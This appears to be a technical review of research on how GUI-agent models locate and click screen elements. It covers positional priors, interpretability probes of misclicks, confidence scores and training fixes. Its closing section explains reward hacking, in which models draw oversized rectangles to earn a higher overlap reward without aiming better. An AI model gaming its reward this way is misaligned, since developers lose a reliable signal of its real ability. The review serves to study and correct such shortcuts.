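
- the original page;
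- a restyled page, with the buttons in random order and a different visual design;
- the page at 70% browser zoom;
- the page with text about 20% smaller.

Each version also has two instructions. The direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". The relational one describes the target's position relative to the nearest clickable element, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'".

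The three models each have 7 billion parameters. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further GUI training, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B trained further on clicking with reinforcement learning. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over prompts with and without a request to reason first.

| Model | Direct | Relational | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
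| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |

Relational instructions lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points, although the screenshot and target stayed the same. This is evidence against a fixed click, since an agent that ignored the words would have scored the same on both kinds of instruction. The models responded to the words, but often in the wrong way. In one example, a model directly instructed to click the "First Name" box clicked the label above it instead. This tendency to click matching text would be more harmful with a relational instruction, because the only text such an instruction quotes belongs to another element.

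GUI training improved UI-TARS-1.5 on direct instructions but made it worse than its base model on relational ones, much as it did with requests for elements that don't exist. GTA1's higher score suggests the loss is reversible.

The models also did better on "right" than on "left", the reverse of what Jahin and Parvez found, even though both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A preference for the left is therefore not a general feature of these models, and the direction of the preference may depend on the screens or on how the researchers chose the landmarks.

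At 70% zoom, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points, and 9 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models memorise absolute positions at a fixed scale. They saw some models click whatever was now in the target's old position, but give no count.

The size of the drop suggests that such clicks are uncommon. If a page shrinks toward its top left corner, a target at (1000, 600) moves to (700, 420), about 350 pixels away. An agent that repeated its old coordinates would miss nearly every target except those near the corner, but UI-TARS-1.5 hit 84.9% with direct instructions. Zooming out also halves the area of each target, so some of the drop probably comes from agents missing the smaller targets.

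The restyled pages are a better test of memorised positions, because changing the order of the buttons can move the target without shrinking it. Only one of the 12 comparisons on these pages showed a significant drop. The models may therefore depend less on the usual order of buttons than the zoom results suggest, although the researchers don't report how far the targets moved.

Restyling changed many individual results but had little effect on the average. Of 4,680 comparisons, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. At 70% zoom, 485 went from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, since the paper's two sets of results for the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5 differ slightly. Smaller text had no significant effect in any comparison.

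### A failed repair

Wang and colleagues then tried to make UI-TARS-1.5-7B more robust by training it on altered pages of the same kinds. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.042% of its parameters. They trained some versions on 6,500 examples and others on about 25,000, and for comparison trained one version on 25,000 examples from existing grounding datasets.

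None of this training helped. Average accuracy on the original pages was 63.3% before training and 63.1% after training on 6,500 altered examples. With 25,000 examples, it was 62.9% in one version and 61.4% in another that went through the data three times. Training on the existing datasets also gave 62.9%. Zooming out remained about as harmful, lowering accuracy on direct instructions by 5.9 points after the longest training, compared with 5.6 for the original model.

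The researchers conclude that more data made the model worse, but repetition may be partly responsible, given the difference between one pass and three. The smallest declines could also be noise. Yuan and colleagues found that retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its ScreenSpot-v2 accuracy by up to 2.6 points. The longest training lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2's desktop items by about 6 points, which is harder to attribute to noise.

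The experiment shows that a small amount of supervised training on varied screens is not enough for this model. Wang and colleagues tried only one small size of LoRA, and they don't claim that other training methods would fail too.

### Instructions written to make a model fail

Researchers can also search for valid instructions that a model gets wrong. In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) first wrote about 17 descriptions for each of 100 elements on Windows screens, some based on the element's appearance and others on its position or surroundings. They tested 12 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's Operator agent clicked outside the target for 13.5% of the descriptions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B for 20.6%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 41.2% and Jedi-7B for 77.4%.

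The researchers also made small changes to clear, direct instructions, using misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases. Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 missed under 3% of the time on these, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B under 5%. The models did worse as descriptions relied less on appearance and more on position. This fits the results for relational instructions on web pages and suggests that the problem is how the instruction identifies the element, rather than unfamiliar wording.

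Jandial and colleagues measured consistency by how far a model's clicks for the same element spread from their average position. A small spread is normally a good sign, but it needs to be read together with accuracy, because an agent that clicked the same spot regardless of the instruction would have no spread. A high miss rate with almost no spread would suggest that behavior, and none of the 12 models showed this pattern on average.

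The researchers used GPT-4.1 in a loop for the search. GPT-4.1 analyzed instructions that a model had followed correctly, identified what had made them easy and wrote harder ones, for example by referring to nearby or similar-looking elements. The loop stopped after ten rounds or once it had produced five instructions that made the model fail. GPT-4.1 then picked the best valid one, if any, and people checked the result.

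They ran this search on 50 screens for two open models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B. Up to 84% of the selected instructions were valid descriptions of the target. The rest contained errors, so a model's failure on them meant little. Judging from the paper's other percentages, the share of screens on which the search found a valid instruction was lower, about 64% (32 of 50) with UGround and 72% (36 of 50) with ShowUI.

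Many of these instructions also caused other models to fail. Those written for UGround made Qwen2.5-VL-7B fail 62.5% of the time, UI-TARS-1.5-7B 34.4% and Operator 12.5%. The models evidently share some weaknesses, but these could include trouble with small targets and similar-looking icons as well as positional priors. The search is designed to find failures, so it can't show how often users would run into them. To test for positional priors this way, a researcher would have to check whether the wrong clicks land where that kind of element usually appears.

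### Moving one target across the screen

*ScreenHaystack* (2026) tests the effect of location more directly. It inserts an artificial target into a high-resolution screenshot at each point of a 40 by 40 grid in turn, and maps where a model can find it. The target and the instruction stay the same, so differences across the map come mainly from location. A model that prefers the left would be more accurate there, and the test doesn't depend on interpreting words such as "left".

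Such a map could still miss the habit that SeeClick appears to have. An artificial icon may have no usual place on a screen, so a model is unlikely to have learned to look for it in a corner. Researchers could test for the habit by moving a close button around the screen and recording where the wrong clicks land.

There is also little evidence on current frontier models. The strongest models in the minimal-pair study are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. The web-page study includes no commercial models, and Jandial and colleagues tested only one commercial agent among their 12, Operator from January 2025. None of the three studies includes Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

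## What happens inside the model when it misclicks

A model can misclick because it never found the target, or because it found the target and then wrote the wrong coordinates. Two examples from *GUI-Perturbed* suggest that the second kind of error occurs. When Wang and colleagues asked a model to click "Notifications", it reasoned correctly that the item was in the left sidebar, between "Privacy and data" and "Security and logins", but its coordinates pointed elsewhere. In another case, a model correctly named the link to the left of "Side effects" but clicked a link on the right.

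Written reasoning is only indirect evidence of how a model chooses its coordinates, so researchers have also examined the intermediate numbers that models compute. This requires access to a model's internals, and the results below all come from open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

### One coloured square

*Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B by instructing it to click a coloured square on a plain gray image of 476 by 476 pixels. The square measured 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the patch that the language model receives as one token, and filled exactly one cell of a 17 by 17 grid. Five colours and 289 positions gave 1,445 images.

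| Where the model clicked | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On the square | 413 | 28.6% |
| One patch below | 837 | 57.9% |
| Two patches below | 76 | 5.3% |
| Elsewhere | 119 | 8.2% |

The paper's abstract gives an error rate of about 50%, but these counts give 71.4%. Neo and colleagues may have meant only the clicks one patch below the target, which make up 81% of the errors. The screen contained nothing else, so distracting elements or a confusing instruction can't explain these errors.

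### Three ways to look inside

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's hidden state, a list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into logits, which are scores for every possible next token.

The logit lens applies this final conversion to an earlier layer, to show what the model would write if it stopped there:

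logits at layer ℓ = W × (hidden state at layer ℓ)

Here W is the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that lets non-experts use these methods, shows the results as a grid with a row for each token, a column for each layer and the top-ranked word in each cell. Neo and colleagues applied the lens just before each digit of the coordinates. The probability of the digit that UI-TARS went on to write jumped to a high value in the last two layers, even when the digit was wrong.

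The model may have chosen the digit earlier than this suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the lens treats an earlier hidden state as if it were already in the format the output step uses. If an earlier layer contains the answer in another format, the lens won't show it.

Activation patching tests whether a particular hidden state affects a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on one image, replaces a single hidden state with the corresponding one from another image, and checks whether the answer changes. Neo and colleagues used two images of a blue square, one centred at (154, 154) and the other at (238, 238), and measured how far each replacement moved the first digit from "1" towards "2". Replacements had a strong effect in layers 21 to 25 at a marker token that precedes the coordinates, and the largest effect in the last two layers at the opening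 bracket, just before the first digit. The researchers suggest that the model stores the position at the marker and retrieves it when it starts writing the coordinates.

A linear probe estimates something from a hidden state by taking a weighted sum of the state's numbers. Neo and colleagues fitted probes on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. Around layer 14, the probes recovered the square's true position with an average error below 10 pixels. This is usually close enough to identify the right patch, since a patch's edge is 14 pixels from its centre. For the coordinates that the model eventually wrote, the average error was 16 to 20 pixels. Another probe predicted whether the model would click one patch too low. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on images with and without this error, was 80% in the late layers, compared with 50% for guessing.

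Neo and colleagues conclude that the middle layers contain the correct position and that later processing leads to the wrong answer.

### How strong is the evidence for a late error?

The probes give good evidence that the model had located the square. The evidence that the late layers then corrupted the position is weaker, because the patching experiment used only one pair of images and tracked the first digit, which belongs to the horizontal coordinate, while the errors are vertical.

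UI-TARS writes the horizontal coordinate first and then the vertical one, and both tokens that the researchers probed come before the coordinates. The model may not have worked out which vertical coordinate to write by then. This would also explain why the probes recovered the square's position better than the model's eventual answer, even if nothing was corrupted at the marker.

The probe may instead reach 80% just by detecting the row, if the model makes the error more often in some rows of the grid than in others. Researchers could check this by predicting the errors from the square's true coordinates alone. If that also gives 80%, the probe has not found a separate trace of the error.

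A better patching experiment would use two images with squares of different colours in the same cell, where the model clicks correctly on one and too low on the other. For a square centred at y = 154, a click one patch too low would land at y = 182, so the researcher could track whether the second digit is "5" or "8". If copying a hidden state from the successful run into the failed run corrects that digit, the error arises at or before that point in the model.

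### Did real interfaces teach the model to click too low?

Neo and colleagues suggest that UI-TARS may have learned from real interfaces that clickable elements lie below eye-catching features. Menus open downwards, for example, and buttons often form vertical lists. If this is right, the downward error occurs because the model applies this positional prior where it doesn't hold. They offer this only as a hypothesis and leave open whether the error comes from the model's training or its architecture.

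The model's performance on real web pages is evidence against the hypothesis. UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 91.0% of targets in *GUI-Perturbed* when the instruction named them directly. A click 28 pixels below the centre of an element misses it if the element is less than 56 pixels tall, as most text links are. The model therefore can't be clicking that far below the target on most ordinary pages, where a habit learned from interfaces should appear. Perhaps the habit affects clicks only when the screen has no other structure to guide them.

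Another possible cause is a coordinate-scaling fault. According to ByteDance's *UI-TARS* documentation, models based on Qwen2.5-VL, like this one, use absolute coordinates, meaning pixel positions rather than fractions of the screen. If software halves a screenshot before the model receives it, an output of 400 corresponds to pixel 800 on the original screen and must be doubled before the click. Jahin and Parvez had this problem with GPT-5 on ScreenSpot-Pro, where its coordinates referred to a shrunken copy of the screen. The clicks landed far from their targets until the researchers resized the images themselves and scaled the coordinates back.

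A scaling error in the model's vertical coordinates fits the counts for the coloured squares surprisingly well. If the coordinates are all 10% too large, the error in the top five rows is less than half a patch, so the click still lands on the square. In the next ten rows the click lands one patch too low, and in the bottom two it falls off the image. Each row has 85 images, so this would give 425 correct clicks, 850 clicks one patch too low and 170 others. The actual counts are 413, 837 and 195.

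But other details don't fit a simple resizing fault. Neo and colleagues report that the clicks cluster around the centres of patches, whereas stretching the coordinates would move clicks gradually further from the centres. The images are also square, so such a fault should cause horizontal errors as large as the vertical ones.

A patch-offset fault, where the model gives a patch the coordinates of the one below it, would explain why the errors come in whole patches. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this translation from position to coordinates could go wrong. Qwen2.5-VL labels each patch with a position code made of rotations at different frequencies, and has to learn which codes correspond to which pixel numbers. The code uses middle frequencies for height and low frequencies for width, so the model might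 well make different errors on the two axes. But low frequencies distinguish neighbouring positions less sharply, which should make horizontal errors more likely than vertical ones, and the error here is downward. The researchers did not test their account on this error.

Running the same images through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model, would help locate the cause. If it clicked the squares correctly, the error would come from UI-TARS's additional training. If it also clicked too low, the cause would predate that training, but it could still be a bias learned from interfaces, because Qwen2.5-VL had GUI training of its own. A model with the same architecture and no GUI training would be a better comparison.

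*Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* reports the closest existing test of the base model. It showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a red box and a black cursor on a white background and asked whether the cursor was inside the box. The model did well only when the box was near the centre of the image. It therefore has trouble with positions even on an otherwise empty screen, but a yes-or-no question can't show whether its clicks would be too low.

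Breaking down the errors by row and doubling the image size would distinguish between the three explanations. In a doubled image, the square is 56 pixels tall and covers four patches.

| Explanation | Errors in the original images | Errors in the doubled images |
|---|---|---|
| Habit learned from interfaces | Similar in every row | Below the square, probably by about its new height |
| Scaling fault | Grow from top to bottom | Grow from top to bottom, and are twice as large in pixels |
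| Patch-offset fault | One patch in every row | Still 28 pixels, now half the square's height |

Researchers would need to compare the average direction and size of the errors, because resizing also changes individual answers unpredictably. *MVP* (2026) tested GTA1-7B, a model built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on ScreenSpot-Pro. Enlarging the images by 50% changed 9.8% of its answers from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right. Shifting the images by 28 pixels changed 7.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

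### Real screenshots

On real screenshots, too, models often locate a target that they fail to click. In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of the image responded most strongly to the instruction at each layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. Between layers 19 and 23, the strongest region covered the target in up to 69.0% of cases, averaged over four benchmarks. By the last layer, this had fallen to 14.0%.

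The researchers interpret the fall as a loss of evidence before the model writes its answer. The fall may be partly harmless, since the last layer has to prepare the next token and may no longer need to point to a place in the image. The researchers also compare the model's 53.1% accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro with the 93.5% of cases in which at least one of the five strongest regions covered the target. This overstates the gap because it compares five guesses with one.

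Intervening on the model's attention gives better evidence. Strengthening attention to the target region raised accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points, while strengthening attention to randomly chosen parts of the image helped little or lowered accuracy by up to 1.1 points. So the model's internal evidence about the target does influence the click. But the gain is small, so weak attention to the right region probably explains only a minority of the errors.

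Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Happens Before Decoding?* that the model has largely chosen where to click before it writes anything, and that writing the coordinates rarely corrects a wrong choice. They tracked the attention of Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro from the moment it had processed the screenshot and instruction until it finished writing. Its attention was spread over several candidate elements at the start and narrowed sharply after the first token. When the final click was wrong, the centre of attention stayed far from the correct element throughout.

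If several candidates remain at the start and only one after the first token, the model may instead choose as it begins to write. Either way, the model chooses the wrong element in these errors, whereas on the coloured squares it chose the right element but gave the wrong coordinates. The two studies are compatible if the target is usually among the candidates but the model sometimes chooses another element.

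Attention maps are also a rough guide to what a model has located. *MVP* tested clicking the centre of the patch that received the most attention, instead of having the model write coordinates. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this method hit 14.8% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets, compared with 55.0% for written coordinates. With the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it hit 14.8%, compared with 11.3% for written coordinates, so at least some of that model's errors must come from writing the position rather than finding it.

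### The Peak Sharpness Score

If a model assigned lower probabilities to its wrong clicks, a developer could catch them without knowing where the target is. Coordinate-based models don't provide a confidence estimate with their answers, as *SafeGround* (2026) points out, so researchers have to derive one. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this from the scores a model gives to the digits 0 to 9.

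They first sorted clicks into four types:

- a correct response lands inside the target;
- a biased hallucination lands outside it but within a set distance;
- a misleading hallucination lands on or near another icon;
- a confusion hallucination lands near no icon at all.

To apply these categories, the researchers placed unfamiliar icons at random on Windows wallpapers and tested two 2-billion-parameter models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B. A substantial share of the errors were biased hallucinations, and only a small share were confusion hallucinations. A default click on an empty spot would usually count as a confusion hallucination, so such clicks were evidently rare. But randomly placed icons have no usual position, and the test had no pop-ups to trigger a habit like SeeClick's.

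The sorting also favours near misses because the algorithm checks the distance to the target first, so a click on a neighbouring icon counts as biased if the target is close enough. ShowUI-2B got 75.9% right on ScreenSpot. About 36% of its errors there were within 0.05 of the target in relative distance, and just over half were more than 0.10 away.

The Peak Sharpness Score (PSS) looks at the digit that matters most in each coordinate. In (0.71, 0.23), these are the 7 and the 2. Let v₀ to v₉ be the model's values for the ten digits, and m the highest of them, at digit p. The score combines m with the average slope on each side of the peak:

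left slope = (m − v₀) / p

right slope = (m − v₉) / (9 − p)

PSS = 4.5 × m × [p × left slope + (9 − p) × right slope] / 9

Tao and colleagues intended the score to be high when the model is confident and neighbouring digits have similar values, as they should if the model is choosing between nearby positions. But the formula simplifies to

PSS = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2)

so the digits between the peak and the two ends have no effect. If the peak is at 0 or 9, one slope is missing, and the published formula becomes 2 × m × |v₉ − v₀| / 9. The table shows three invented cases, with all other values at zero.

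| Values | What the model is choosing between | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for 7, 0.2 each for 6 and 8 | Neighbouring positions | 0.36 |
| 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 2 | Opposite sides of the screen | 0.36 |
| 0.6 for 9, 0.4 for 8 | Neighbouring positions at the edge | 0.08 |

The score can't distinguish the first two cases, though it was designed to. It is also much lower for a peak at the edge than for an equally high peak in the middle.

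In the experiments on ScreenSpot, PSS gave some indication of how accurate a click was. For ShowUI-2B, it averaged 0.59 for correct clicks, 0.54 for near misses and 0.40 for other errors. For UGround-V1-2B, the averages were 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25. Scores for near misses did not differ significantly from those for correct clicks, which suggests that the models had usually found the right element in those cases.

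However, the scores vary too much to judge a single click. Assuming normal distributions, a random correct click would score higher than a random error of the last type about 66% of the time for ShowUI and 76% for UGround. The score is almost useless for the general model Qwen2-VL-7B, which averaged 0.34 for correct clicks and 0.32 for other errors.

### Cropping around the first click

Tao and colleagues also tried to correct near misses without retraining. Their method, Context-Aware Cropping, takes the model's first click, crops the screenshot to a region around it that is 80% of the screen's width and height, and runs the model again on the crop. Accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 75.1% to 79.0% for ShowUI, from 77.7% to 79.1% for UGround and from 47.7% to 53.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B. But accuracy on mobile icons fell by 2.6 points for ShowUI and 5.6 for UGround, the two GUI-trained models.

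Cropping also raised the score of wrong clicks. UGround's average PSS for errors far from the target rose from 0.25 to 0.46, the same as for its near misses. Cropping would therefore make it harder for a developer to catch bad clicks by their low scores, even though the model makes fewer errors.

The method can do little about a habitual corner click. If the first click is at (0.95, 0.05), the crop can't extend past the edge of the screen, so it removes the left and bottom fifths and keeps the top right corner, which is also the top right corner of the new image. An agent that clicks there out of habit will click almost the same place on the original screen again, and it can no longer click a target in the removed area.

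### Can confidence reveal a default click?

A model can learn a default click, and be confident in it, because the button was usually in the same position in the training data. If the model ignores the screenshot, then wherever the button is now, it gives that position a probability close to how often the button was there in training, so its confidence gives no information about the current screen. UI-TARS's wrong clicks on the coloured squares, whatever their cause, show that a model can give a wrong coordinate a high probability.

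Tao and colleagues found that average confidence was lower for clicks that landed near no icon (confusion hallucinations) than for correct clicks. They measured confidence with perplexity, which is 1 when a model assigns probability 1 to every token and rises as those probabilities fall. Perplexity was 1.12 for correct clicks and 1.33 for confusion hallucinations, which corresponds to average token probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.75. Confidence was still fairly high for these errors, but some of them may have been guesses rather than habits.

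PSS might appear to detect SeeClick's corner clicks because its formula gives lower scores to edges. The important digits in (0.95, 0.05) are 9 and 0, so both coordinates get the lower score. A correct click on a close button in that corner would score just as low.

A more promising approach is to measure how much the model's confidence depends on the screenshot. Suppose an agent gives the corner click a probability of 0.8. If the probability stays at 0.8 when the researcher replaces the screenshot with a blank one, the screenshot did not affect the choice. If it drops to 0.1, the agent used something on the screen, though that could be the pop-up's frame rather than the button. The researcher could find out which by moving the button and leaving the frame in place.

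## Reducing shortcuts through training

Developers can try to prevent shortcuts by changing a model's training examples, loss, output format or reward. They usually judge these changes by accuracy on ordinary grounding benchmarks, where habitual clicks can also be correct, so higher accuracy doesn't show that a model relies less on shortcuts. The results below come from open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters.

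### Learning from tempting mistakes

When a user asks to see the details of an invoice, an agent may click "Pay now" instead of "Review details". Ordinary grounding data contain only the correct position, so they don't identify the button the model is likely to confuse with the target. *ConClick*, published in October 2026, adds these wrong buttons to the training data.

The researchers first sorted 161,640 predictions from ten models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used software that detects interface elements to determine whether each wrong click had landed on another element or on the background, and recorded whether it fell inside a rectangle three times as wide and tall as the target. Most wrong clicks hit other elements, whereas random clicks would have done so only about 23% to 39% of the time. Several models also chose the same wrong element on 55% to 79% of the items that at least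 two models got wrong, depending on the dataset.

Shared mistakes could come from a label that resembles the instruction, an icon that looks like the target, or a shared expectation about where the target should be. The sorting can't separate these causes because it records where a click fell relative to the target, not its position on the screen. It would count a habitual click in the top right corner as a distant miss.

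To build the training set, the researchers looked for items on which two of the models had clicked the same wrong element. They then used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to check that the annotated target was right and the element the models had clicked was wrong. This left 4,292 pairs, and the researchers added an equal number of ordinary examples.

During training, each region of the screen gets a score S, which depends on how strongly the last token of the prompt attends to the image patches in that region. The contrastive loss has two parts:

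loss = −log [e^S(target) / Σ e^S(candidate)] + 0.5 × log [1 + e^(0.3 + S(wrong element) − S(target))]

The first part compares the target with all the candidates, which are the target itself, the annotated wrong element and up to three other high-scoring regions. The second part shrinks as the target's lead over the annotated wrong element grows past a margin of 0.3.

Suppose "Review details" scores 1.0, "Pay now" scores 1.4, and there are no other candidates. The first part of the loss is log(1 + e^0.4) = 0.91 and the second is 0.5 × log(1 + e^0.7) = 0.55, for a total of 1.46. If training raises the score of the target, "Review details," to 2.4, the total falls to 0.51. The researchers added a tenth of this loss to the usual loss on the coordinates.

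The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro. The last column is 100% minus the other two, and consists mostly of clicks on the background.

| Training | Correct | Wrong element | Other misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.71% | 33.84% | 11.45% |
| Coordinates only, random examples | 59.90% | 32.64% | 7.46% |
| Coordinates only, ConClick's examples | 62.43% | 32.26% | 5.31% |
| ConClick's examples and contrastive loss | 66.03% | 30.30% | 3.67% |

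Accuracy rose by 11.32 points, but clicks on wrong elements fell by only 3.54 points, so most of the gain came from fewer misses of other kinds, although the method targets clicks on wrong elements. Training on random examples accounted for 5.19 points of the gain. Part of that may be due to a change of format, since the untrained model used its own prompt and pixel coordinates, while the trained versions used a scale from 0 to 1,000.

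The contrastive loss itself added 3.60 points and reduced wrong-element clicks by 1.96 points. Its average gain across three benchmarks was 2.18 points for this model and about one point each for InternVL3.5-8B and the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

ConClick's evaluation shows which kind of mistake became rarer, so it is more informative than accuracy alone. It doesn't measure shortcut use, which would require a further test, such as swapping the target and the wrong element on the screen.

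### Output without coordinates

Some models never write coordinates. GUI-Actor and V2P, both from 2025, score the patches of the image with a dedicated output layer and click where the score is highest. Kim, Chen and colleagues, in *Look Where You’re Told*, give the calculation for models of this kind:

attention over patches = softmax(zᵀZ / √d)

Here z is a list of d numbers that represents the instruction, and Z contains a list of the same length for each patch. Patches whose numbers match the instruction's get a high score, and the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

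This design should prevent errors like UI-TARS's clicks below the coloured square, but it doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right element. In *ConClick*'s tests on ScreenSpot-Pro, about 6% of V2P-7B's clicks missed every element, compared with 17% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which writes coordinates. But V2P clicked a wrong element 41.68% of the time and GUI-Actor-7B 43.83%, compared with 33.02% for UI-TARS. These models also differ in their training data, so the form of the output may not be the only reason for these differences.

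A model that selects patches can still have a positional prior, because the vector representing a patch can encode its position as well as its appearance. Suppose that for the instruction "close the window", a patch showing a cross gets 2 points for its appearance, and any patch in the top right corner gets 3 points for its position. When the cross is in that corner, its patch scores 5. When the cross is elsewhere, its patch scores 2 and the empty corner scores 3, so the model clicks the corner, which has a probability of 73% in a softmax over these two patches.

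Developers can't simply remove the position information, since the model needs it to find "the button to the left of Save". The training signal doesn't discourage guessing from usual positions either. *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss for choosing a patch as −log of the total probability on patches that overlap the target's rectangle. As with SeeClick's loss, a model can lower it by favouring the corner where close buttons usually are.

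PixelOne first picks a 32-by-32-pixel patch and then a pixel within it. The fully trained 35-billion-parameter version averaged 83.8% on four benchmarks, and the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 80.6%. The larger version took 0.43 seconds per click.

Patch scores make a positional prior easier to measure. A researcher could give the model a blank screen and the instruction "close the window", and the resulting map would show which locations the model scores highest when no button is present.

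### Reconstructing the instruction

Kim and colleagues, who work at Amazon, point out that attention trained on target rectangles may reflect spurious correlations instead of a real match between instruction and element. Their remedy, Attention Cycle-Consistency, trains the model to attend to regions from which the instruction can be recovered. It works in a cycle:

1. The model reads the instruction and spreads its attention, A, over the patches.
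2. It averages the features of the patches, giving more weight to those with more attention.
3. A separate language model, GPT-2 medium, tries to reconstruct the instruction from this average.
4. The grounding model uses the reconstructed instruction to produce a second attention map, Â.

The full loss is

grounding loss + 0.3 × (reconstruction error + difference between A and Â + |H(A) − 0.5|)

The difference between the two maps is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. H(A) is the entropy of the attention, which is low when a few patches receive most of it. The last term therefore favours concentrated attention, though not on a single patch. Developers discard GPT-2 after training, so it does not slow the agent down when it runs.

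Kim and colleagues added these terms to GUI-Actor and to GUI-AIMA, another model that locates targets by attention. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor 2B | 86.24 → 86.71% | 44.59 → 44.78% | 52.48 → 54.43% |
| GUI-Actor 3B | 88.99 → 88.13% | 48.01 → 50.98% | 58.87 → 60.64% |
| GUI-AIMA 2B | 88.99 → 89.07% | 47.25 → 48.45% | 55.50 → 55.85% |
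| GUI-AIMA 3B | 90.41 → 91.35% | 55.15 → 57.05% | 60.99 → 61.52% |

Eleven of the twelve results improved, so there is probably a small real effect. But most of the gains are under two points, and a different random seed alone can change a grounding model's accuracy by that much.

The ablation, which used GUI-Actor 3B on ScreenSpot-Pro, suggests that the reconstruction matters most. With the reconstruction error alone, accuracy was 50.16%, 2.15 points above the baseline. Adding the comparison of the two maps raised accuracy to 50.60%, and adding the entropy term as well raised it to 50.98%. Each of these two additions gained only six or seven of the benchmark's 1,581 items.

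The share of attention inside the target's rectangle rose from 12.8% to 17.3%. This is evidence that the training moved attention towards the targets, but it doesn't show why the model attends there. If close buttons are always in the top right corner, the model can complete the cycle perfectly by relying on position alone. GPT-2 can learn to write "close" whenever the attended features come from that corner, and the word "close" will send attention back there.

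The method should help more when the same screen position can hold different kinds of element. If the top right corner sometimes contains a close button and sometimes a profile picture, position alone is not enough to reconstruct the instruction, so the features must also carry information about appearance. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy and attention, so we don't yet know whether their models follow a button when it moves.

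### Explanations as training data

Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *GUI-CIDER* that training on recorded actions leads agents to take a different shortcut, memorising sequences without understanding what the actions do. They train the agent on written explanations before it learns from the recordings, a step they call "causal internalization".

For each recorded step, a language model breaks the user's task into a plan. A vision-language model then describes the screen before and after the action, what triggered the change, which interface function produced it, and why the action suited the task. The agent trains on this text, without screenshots, by predicting the next token.

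Calling this procedure "causal" overstates what it does. The explaining model is given what happened and generates a plausible reason afterwards. Nobody intervenes on the interface to test causes, which is the approach de Haan and colleagues propose. The generated reason can therefore be wrong, as in the paper's own example, which describes swiping down from the status bar as the standard Android gesture for opening the list of apps. On standard Android, that gesture opens the notifications.

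The selection of examples is also simpler than its name suggests. It favours texts with many words from a fixed list, such as "if", "because" and "due to", but also "before", "check" and "while". A second score, d, is meant to remove repetitive examples. If f is the score for causal words, the probability of keeping an example is

g = 1 / (1 + αd) + λf × (1 − 1 / (1 + αd))

where α and λ are adjustable constants. The researchers describe d as high for examples in crowded regions, where many texts are similar. But their formula calculates d from an example's distance to its nearest neighbours, which is large for isolated examples. With α = 1 and no causal words, the formula would always keep an example with d = 0, typically a near-duplicate, and would discard the most isolated one half the time. If the code follows the printed formula, the selection does the opposite of what the researchers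 intended.

The training improved results on three collections of phone tasks. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the explanations before the usual training on recordings raised its share of correct steps from 58.16% to 60.33% on AITZ, from 65.34% to 66.82% on AndroidControl and from 71.74% to 73.36% on GUI-Odyssey. The paper highlights an average improvement of 9.70% in success on whole tasks, but this is a relative figure, averaged over the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The absolute gains range from 0.13 to 1.89 percentage points.

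Before any training on recordings, the 8-billion-parameter model got 42.34% of GUI-Odyssey steps right without the selection step, 48.55% with it, and 44.16% with no explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered data encourage shortcuts. However, they measured only success, and they compared the selected examples with the full set rather than with a random selection of the same size. Their scoring also accepts clicks up to 14% away from the recorded position, which could hide many habitual clicks.

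### How rewards create and preserve habits

Reinforcement learning can introduce its own shortcuts. GUI-G1 identified one in which models exploit the size of the rectangle they output. A reward for placing the rectangle's centre inside the target doesn't depend on the rectangle's size. A reward for overlap, meaning the area shared by the output and target rectangles divided by the total area they cover, does depend on size, but not always in the intended way.

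Suppose the target is 100 pixels wide, and the model's rectangle has the right height but is centred 50 pixels too far to the right. If the rectangle is 100 pixels wide, it overlaps the target by 50 pixels out of a combined width of 150, for a reward of 0.33. If it is 200 pixels wide, it covers the whole target, for a reward of 100/200 = 0.5. A model that often aims badly can therefore get a higher reward by drawing larger rectangles, without getting better at finding the target.

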